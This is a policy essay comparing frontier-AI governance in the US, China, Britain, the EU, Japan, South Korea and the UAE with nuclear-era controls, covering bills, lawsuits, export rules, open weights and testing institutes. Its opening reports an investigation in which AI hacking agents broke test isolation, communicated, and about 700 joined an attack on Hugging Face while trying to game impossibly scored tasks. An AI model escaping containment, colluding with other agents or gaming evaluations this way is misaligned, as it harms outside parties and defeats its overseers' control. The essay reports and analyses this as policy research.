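In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and that the attack grew out of their attempts to cheat. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

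The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents to analyse much of the material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their evidence is still much better than a company's own account would have been.

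The break-in met most of Birkland's conditions, because it was sudden, unusual and a sign of worse to come. But the public learned about it in stages. The attack began on 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, and METR published its findings on 26 August. The break-in also left no identifiable group of injured people to demand a law.

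### What followed in law

A Democrat and a Republican in the House announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to shut down or slow their models and to report serious incidents. Fines could reach $20 million a day, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors. The sponsors cited the break-in, but the posted draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

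Another bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also had earlier origins, since its sponsors took it from a broader draft bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Both bills fit Kingdon's account of proposals waiting for a problem. The incident did produce some new ideas. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, describes a congressman's request for rules on how developers contain their models during tests.

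Congress did not pass either bill before the midterms. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators from both parties had been negotiating a separate safety bill, largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Those talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

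OpenAI was by then lobbying for mandatory national safety rules, so industry opposition is not a full explanation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) points to a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were present, but the political conditions were missing.

California did more. By mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two laws to set up independent assessments of frontier models and a register of AI auditors, though it is unclear how much the break-in influenced them. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking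 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. He began investigating after the break-in, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point may be true, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people, and it supports general rules more than it supports leaving the company alone.

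The lawsuit also differs greatly from nuclear-style control. Bonta is using ordinary state law after the event and has to convince a court, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse permission in advance.

It is too early to rule out a federal law in response to the break-in. One of Birkland's main examples is the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 512 days later, even though Congress had been arguing over similar bills since the 1970s. By 5 December 2026, only 137 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

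A disaster that killed many people might produce much stricter controls than Mythos or the break-in did. But in 1946 Congress only had to keep a nuclear monopoly the Army had already built. After an AI disaster, it would have to take models and data centres away from private companies, and people would already have copies of models almost as good.

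## China's treatment of its AI companies

China's leaders face no legal obstacle to taking over an AI company, because the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts. An American president would need new laws to do so. China also has a precedent in the secret programme that produced its nuclear weapons.

### The weapons programme of the 1950s to 1970s

In January 1955, Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union helped until 1959, when it refused to hand over a sample bomb, and it recalled its experts in 1960. China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970.

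From November 1962 a Central Special Commission directed China's nuclear work, and it later took on missiles and satellites. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, and the other 14 members were vice-premiers and ministers. It could therefore order almost any part of the state to supply people and materials. A military commission under Marshal Nie Rongzhen managed much of the research. Officials assigned scientists to the programme and sent them to remote sites, including a closed weapons laboratory on the grasslands of Qinghai. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked under a false name for 17 years. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, puts the cost of the first bomb at 10.7 billion yuan, slightly more than the defence budgets of 1957 and 1958 combined.

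China's nuclear programme passes all six tests, but state ownership was normal at the time. By 1956 the state had taken over nearly all private industry, including department stores. Private companies were doing most of China's frontier AI work by 2020, so the government was making a choice when it left them in private hands.

### Industrial plans and content review

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It called for sharing AI between civilian and military users, but its headline targets were economic, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The five-year plan of 2021 listed AI first among frontier technologies. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" policy set a target for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 adds state purchases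 of computing services and evaluation of models, according to The Cairo Review.

China has regulated chatbots more strictly than the United States has. Since 15 August 2023 a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register before offering it to the Chinese public. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August. To pass the tests in a technical standard of February 2024, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services.

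In this review, which resembles a licence, the regulator mostly checks what a chatbot says about politics and other sensitive subjects. The rules also exempt research, companies' internal use, and services offered only to foreigners. A Chinese company could therefore train a model of any size without asking permission.

### State money and small shareholdings

In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. ByteDance makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. In 2023 a fund linked to the regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba media business. These stakes are too small to bring in much money. The government seems to have wanted influence over news and video rather than AI, since it bought into ByteDance before chatbots were popular.

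Some state stakes do provide capital. In March 2025, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) into Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory also known as Z.ai. A national AI investment fund with 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) had started that January.

Even if the national fund spent all its money in a single year, it would add only about a fifth to what private companies invest. China's largest technology companies together invested under $40 billion in AI in 2025, while their four biggest American counterparts invested at least $350 billion, according to U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission figures cited in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The state devoted far more of the country's resources to the bomb. The official defence budgets for 2024 and 2025 together are more than 50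 times the size of the AI fund. Cheap electricity and local subsidies for computing would raise the state's share of AI investment, but they are hard to count.

### What the army buys

Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government encourages civilian companies to supply the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examine purchases that the PLA has made public:

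- Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchase records from 2020. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.
- McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winners. State-owned defence groups won the most contracts. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two were newer suppliers with no declared state ownership.

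Both samples omit secret purchases, which probably include the most sensitive ones. The samples show that the PLA buys from a wide range of suppliers, but contain little evidence that it controls the frontier laboratories. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The tenders don't prove that either company cooperated, because any unit can download the models and run them on its own computers.

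The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, and contrasts them with American companies that supply the Pentagon. But on 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that it says support China's military, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese research centre on trade controls. Two weeks later Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies and barred Chinese government bodies from buying the products of 46. Alibaba sued the Pentagon over the listing, according to a Shenzhen city government trade bulletin (2026).

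### Limits on staff, takeovers and chips

New State Council rules on leaving the country took effect on 15 September 2026. They allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security" or who break the rules on technology exports, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article says outsiders will learn how widely officials use this power only from actual cases.

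The evidence that officials restrict AI researchers in particular comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before travelling abroad. In late September it reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval. Wu (2026) points out in *愈管愈寬* ("Wider and wider"), a report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, that China already had such limits for nuclear scientists, key university researchers and managers of state companies. If Bloomberg's sources are right, officials now apply a rule for nuclear scientists to leading staff at private AI companies. The restriction is still milder than the American one of 1946 because it limits travel, not who may work in the field.

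Beijing has also stopped foreign companies from buying Chinese AI technology. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, although Manus had already moved to Singapore. In early June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that officials had investigated several start-ups that moved abroad. The American government also blocks foreign purchases of sensitive companies, but it would rarely try to undo a deal between two companies based outside the United States.

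Chinese officials have made it harder for their own laboratories to buy the best chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and in September the market regulator accused the company of breaking competition law. Press reports based on unnamed sources describe stronger measures. The Financial Times reported, also in September, that the Cyberspace Administration had told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Reuters reported in November that officials had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. In January 2026, according to Reuters, customs officers blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, and the government then approved several hundred thousand of the chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

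This policy helps Huawei, but it would be an odd choice for a crash programme to build the most powerful AI. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that China had 5% of America's computing power. Epoch AI's data set from 2025 implied that the figure was about 20%. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they use through partners abroad. During the weapons programme, by contrast, the Central Special Commission existed to get scientists whatever they needed.

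### Why Beijing allows companies to give weights away

Leading Chinese companies publish their model weights for anyone to download, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the idea that China treats frontier AI like nuclear technology. No government has ever let a company publish working bomb designs, yet the Chinese government allows these releases when it could easily stop them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reasons that officials must have judged the risk of each major release acceptable.

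Cheung and Wang describe several ways open weights help the state. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. Banks, ministries and the army can run the model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Developers around the world improve the models at no cost to China, which partly makes up for its shortage of chips. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. A manager at Zhipu said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's online service, so Zhipu had to publish its weights to enter the American market.

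A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a more surprising argument for publishing the largest Chinese models. The engineer said that few people have enough computing power to do serious harm with them, and that the United States has enough but already has better models. This is a good reason for the country in second place to publish, but it would no longer apply if China took the lead.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, because the state already monitors what people do online. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets could end it, but American and British testers had rated recent Chinese models well behind the leading models at hacking.

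#### New restrictions in 2026

Beijing began to limit the publication of model weights in 2026 but did not ban it. In May, legal scholars at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court discussed a three-tier system. Companies would only have to register basic open models, advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive would generally stay unpublished. In June and early July, the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping endorsed open source and also called for security and control. Ten days later, the start-up Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a day ahead of schedule.

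In August 2020, while Donald Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China used its list of controlled technologies to require a licence for exporting recommendation algorithms like TikTok's. On 16 October 2026, the government formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of tools that write malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

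The draft treats open models much more leniently. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. It also does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models over the internet. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared.

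The registration duty did not stop new releases. On 22 October, six days after the duty began, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by the same date. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

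DeepSeek has since added its own check on releasing model weights. Under a policy it published on 3 December, a model approved for online use needs a separate approval before DeepSeek can release its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each candidate with the best open and closed models of the time, which could delay the release of a model that is ahead of its competitors.

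#### The closed weights of Qwen4-Max

On 16 November, the day after comments on the export draft closed, Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max. The draft would have made an open release easy to license, and other companies continued to publish their weights. This is evidence against government pressure, although the timing and Alibaba's attendance at the summer talks might suggest it.

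The evidence fits a commercial motive for withholding Qwen4-Max's weights better than it fits government pressure. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the model with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first in the Max line with public weights, according to a summary of the launch on a Korean PyTorch forum (2026). Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about income from online access. Alibaba cut the price of input text by 25% for Qwen4-Max and promised open weights only for smaller models in the series. A company that sells a model over the internet loses customers if competing data centres can offer the same one. As far as the forum summary shows, Alibaba gave no reason in its launch post,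 so government pressure remains possible.

### China and the United States on the six tests

| Test | China, 2020 to 2026 | United States, 2020 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Partial pass: small stakes in Zhipu and a ByteDance subsidiary | Fail |
| Secrecy by law | Fail: companies publish weights and many of their methods | Fail |
| Permission to build or release | Partial pass since 2023, for services to the Chinese public | Partial pass under Biden's reporting duty and during the June 2026 order |
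| State clearance of staff | Partial pass in 2026, if the reports of travel approval are right | Partial pass during the June 2026 order |
| Control of supply abroad | Partial pass since 2020, when recommendation algorithms needed a licence; wider from 2026 | Partial pass since 2022 |
| Public funding | Fail on the visible spending | Fail |

China partly passes four tests and the United States partly passes three. China's controls on releases have also lasted much longer. But neither country fully passes any test, and both fail the secrecy and funding tests.

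For China, the result on funding is the least certain because some state support is hidden. A stricter reader might also fail China on ownership, since a 1% stake in one subsidiary gives the state little that it could not get through informal requests. Formal rules understate official power in a one-party state, so the tests may make China look more relaxed than it is. The Cairo Review argues that this informal power also gives the government less reason to take over a company. It calls the Chinese approach "state steering" and adds that a takeover could drive away the researchers who make a laboratory valuable.

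### A race for general AI, or wider use of ordinary AI?

Observers disagree about what the Chinese government wants from AI. In the United States, people who believe China is running a state-directed race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) often cite it to justify an American Manhattan Project for AI, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission did in 2024. They can point to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and to Xi's call in April 2025 for a "new whole-nation system" in the field, a phrase that echoes how Chinese officials describe the country's nuclear weapons programme. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, CSET, 2025) argues that state-backed institutes are putting AI into the city's industries and public services as a route to AGI that depends less on huge language models. If so, Americans who track only chips and chatbots will overlook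 part of China's progress towards AGI.

Others think the government mainly wants companies and public services to use AI widely. The targets in "AI Plus" support this view, because they measure use and none of them is for building the most capable model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the same commission, describes open models as an industrial strategy in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

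The second view fits the record better up to 2025. A government that wanted AGI as urgently as Mao wanted the bomb would probably have spent far more public money and welcomed every Nvidia chip it could get. It would also have had little reason to let its best laboratories publish their models' weights. China could have a secret project, as it did in the 1960s, but the project would need huge numbers of chips, which even the country's leading companies struggle to obtain.

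The measures of 2026 give more support to the first view, that China is in a race for AGI. According to the Reuters report on the summer talks, Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China, and the founder of a major Chinese security company said the country needed a Mythos of its own. Limits on travel, takeovers and exports all protect a lead in technology, and none of them helps a factory adopt AI. But a government pursuing economic diffusion could also impose them, because it can want its companies to spread ordinary AI while keeping the newest methods at home. If a Chinese laboratory built a model clearly better than any American one, a government that cared mostly about adoption might still let the company publish the weights, whereas one in a race for AGI would almost certainly forbid it.

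## Britain, the European Union and other US allies

Most American allies had no leading AI company of their own to regulate, fund or take over. Their ministries and businesses used American models, and their data centres ran on American chips. Their governments still took very different approaches, from voluntary testing in Britain to fines of 3% of turnover in the European Union.

### Britain's institute

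Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million. Companies at the summit agreed to let governments test their models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most had not yet given the institute that access. Cooperation improved later that year. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart had started with $10 million. Bloomberg calls the British institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

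The institute had ties to the intelligence services from the start. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser sat on the taskforce's advisory board. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or free speech. It works with the defence ministry's laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. But it is still a directorate of the civilian science department and publishes much of its work.

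In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open and closed models. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that in September the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI itself rates as having "critical" cyber capability.

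No British law obliges a company to give the institute access. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but ministers had not made them law by December 2026. Jones describes a private member's bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but such bills rarely pass without government support. Britain therefore fails the test of permission to release. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, calls the institute's access a "system of patronage" that depends on the goodwill of American companies and now, officials suspect, of the American government.

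### The EU's AI Act

The EU chose legislation. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documents, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these duties.

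The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, half the estimate for GPT-4 and a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold. About 3,200 H100 chips could perform that many operations in 90 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will exceed this threshold, and may argue that the model is not dangerous. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

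The Commission can examine a model itself and tell a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American officials had to use export law to get a similar result in June 2026. But the EU does not license models, so a developer that has notified the Commission and done its own tests can release its model without waiting for an answer. The EU has partly met the test of permission to release since August 2025.

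The EU's AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Congress did nearly the reverse in 1946, when it wrote a law to control a weapon and extended it to power stations. The AI Act also exempts research on models before they go on the market, so a company could keep a very capable model in its European laboratory without notifying anyone, as long as it never offered the model to customers or used it in its business there.

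The EU has since postponed part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on those two dates in May 2026. They left the duties on frontier developers in place, and the Commission's power to fine those developers took effect on 2 August 2026.

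### Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but it contains no fines. Japan had already restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, so it was willing to treat that equipment as a security matter while treating AI models as an industry to encourage.

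South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and manage the risks, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least a year. The government has put more effort into a contest to build Korean models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, gave them access to publicly funded chips, and set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

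The most important measure in the United Arab Emirates was a deal with Washington. In May 2025 Donald Trump and the Emirati president announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms allowed imports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. In November the US Commerce Department approved the first sales to G42, equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

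This deal is closer to nuclear supply than the American chip rules for China are, because the Emirates accepted conditions in return for chips. They had done the same for nuclear technology in 2009, when they signed an agreement with the United States that gave them access to American technology in return for giving up uranium enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to bomb material. But the chip deal does not stop the Emirates from training their own models. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute had already trained some, and in September 2023 it published the weights of its Falcon 180B model for anyone to download.

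| | Main law or deal | Duty on developers of the largest models | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Testing by agreement | None | None |
| EU | AI Act | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Cooperate with the government | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Assess and manage risks | Up to 30 million won |
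| United Arab Emirates | Chip deal with the US | None; security terms bind chip buyers | Loss of American export licences |

### How Britain lost and regained atomic secrets

Britain had a strong claim to American atomic research. In 1943 it merged its bomb project into the American one, and about two dozen scientists from its mission worked at Los Alamos. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed privately that full collaboration would continue after the war. Roosevelt died the following April, and his staff misfiled the American copy of the agreement. Most members of Congress did not know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

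After the Act ended the exchange, a small group of ministers under Clement Attlee decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to learn that Attlee had spent close to £100 million on the project, roughly £3 billion in today's money, without clearly telling Parliament. Britain exploded its first bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, six years and two months after Truman signed the Act.

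Despite the ban, the two governments agreed in 1948 to share information in nine limited areas. Talks on a wider exchange followed, but they collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, confessed in early 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union.

Full cooperation returned only in July 1958, when Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" of its own. Britain, which had tested a hydrogen bomb the previous November, was the only country that qualified. Sputnik had made Congress more willing to share, but Britain would not have qualified if it had waited for American help instead of building its own weapons.

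### The cut-off of June 2026

The export order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models shut out Britain and the EU along with everyone else. Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, reported on 15 June that Downing Street was lobbying for an exemption. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported that White House officials signalled there was "zero chance" of one. Weeks earlier, British government testers had helped to test Fable's safeguards by attacking them.

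The European Commission responded more sharply, warning that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and wanted quick action to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

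The first relaxation did little for either of them because it was limited to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Allies had to wait until the order ended.

#### A second exclusion in September

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. Jones reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain feared that only Washington would now review frontier models.

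The reason became clearer on 24 September. Stan, citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems first. A senior official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

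The claim about every model is hard to assess, because the institute tested Astra in the same week that it did not have Mythos 5.1. American testers may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

The White House had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies had commented. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher also writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop, whereas the other reports call it a request. The difference matters in law, but Anthropic appears to have complied either way.

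It remains unclear whether the American review framework limits what companies may show to allied institutes. Trump's June order doesn't forbid such sharing, but Conner still considered the question open two days after the reported reversal. American officials delayed British testing for five or six weeks without citing any rule, and nothing public would stop them from doing so again.

Fuchs's case shows that secrets shared with an ally can leak. But a testing institute poses a smaller risk, since its staff usually question a model on the developer's servers and don't need a copy of the weights. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping British testers out would do little to prevent such a theft.

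### Did the cut-off make allies build their own?

So far the exclusions of 2026 have had a much weaker effect than the exclusion of 1946, though they too have strengthened the argument for independence. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026), for example, argued in July that Britain could not rely on allies and had to build its own technology from chips upwards. Narayan said in October that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

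The money was modest. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these sums, among others:

- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute;
- £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies;
- £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a new laboratory that will also get up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

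Amazon alone spends £60 million on infrastructure about every three hours. The package also put twice as much new money into testing other countries' models as into the fund for British companies. The new laboratory will rely on American models worth up to three times the addition to the fund, although ministers presented the package as a way to cut dependence.

The EU announced a €20 billion plan for large AI data centres in February 2025, more than a year before the June order, and South Korea's contest also came before the order. Their spending is therefore weak evidence of the cut-off's effect. Both were already worried about dependence, and the order gave them a better argument for reducing it.

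There are good reasons why Britain did not repeat its response of 1947. Fable came back after eighteen days, too soon for Britain to have changed an industrial plan. Attlee also had Penney and others who knew how to build a bomb, and his government could pay for the whole project. Britain has many AI researchers in 2026, but a large share of the best work for Google DeepMind, which was a small London company when Google bought it in 2014. The institute's testers knew what Anthropic's models could do, but that is far less useful for building a model than what Penney learned at Los Alamos was for building a bomb. A British model would also have had to compete with Chinese models that could be downloaded.

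Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, put more effort into diplomacy. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under it, humans would keep control of AI systems, developers would report incidents, and independent experts would check how developers manage the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He cited a letter in which the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

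Burnham's plan depends on the access that Britain lost in September. The institute can't check American models on behalf of other countries if the US government can ask the companies to withhold them.

### The network of institutes

Ten governments and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to have their testing bodies work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They jointly tested the same models in several languages to learn why different laboratories got different results.

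The network continued after the change of government in Washington, but with narrower aims. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes.

The network is a weak counterpart to the IAEA, since it has no inspectors and no right to see a model. Its members can agree on how to test models, but each must get access from developers on its own. The White House's September request showed that even the coordinator's access was not guaranteed.

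### Why the allies chose differently

One possible explanation is that governments regulate AI more lightly when they have a promising developer at home. This fits France, which in late 2023 joined Germany and Italy in asking for self-regulation instead of binding duties on general-purpose models, while its start-up Mistral was lobbying for the same thing. Japan, however, had no company near the frontier and still chose the mildest law of the group. South Korea has several serious developers and wrote binding duties, but with a threshold that none of those developers' models was known to have reached.

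Legal powers explain more about the EU's approach. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission could regulate AI as a product on the common market but could not have set up an institute tied to spy agencies, as Britain did. Member states can, however, change the EU's powers by treaty. In 1957 six of them signed the Euratom treaty, which made the European Atomic Energy Community the legal owner of the enriched uranium and plutonium in their civilian nuclear industries. On paper, that went further than anything the EU has done with AI. Britain's Parliament, by contrast, could have required licences for frontier models at any time, and since January 2022 ministers have been able to block the sale of a British AI company on security grounds, but they left model testing voluntary.

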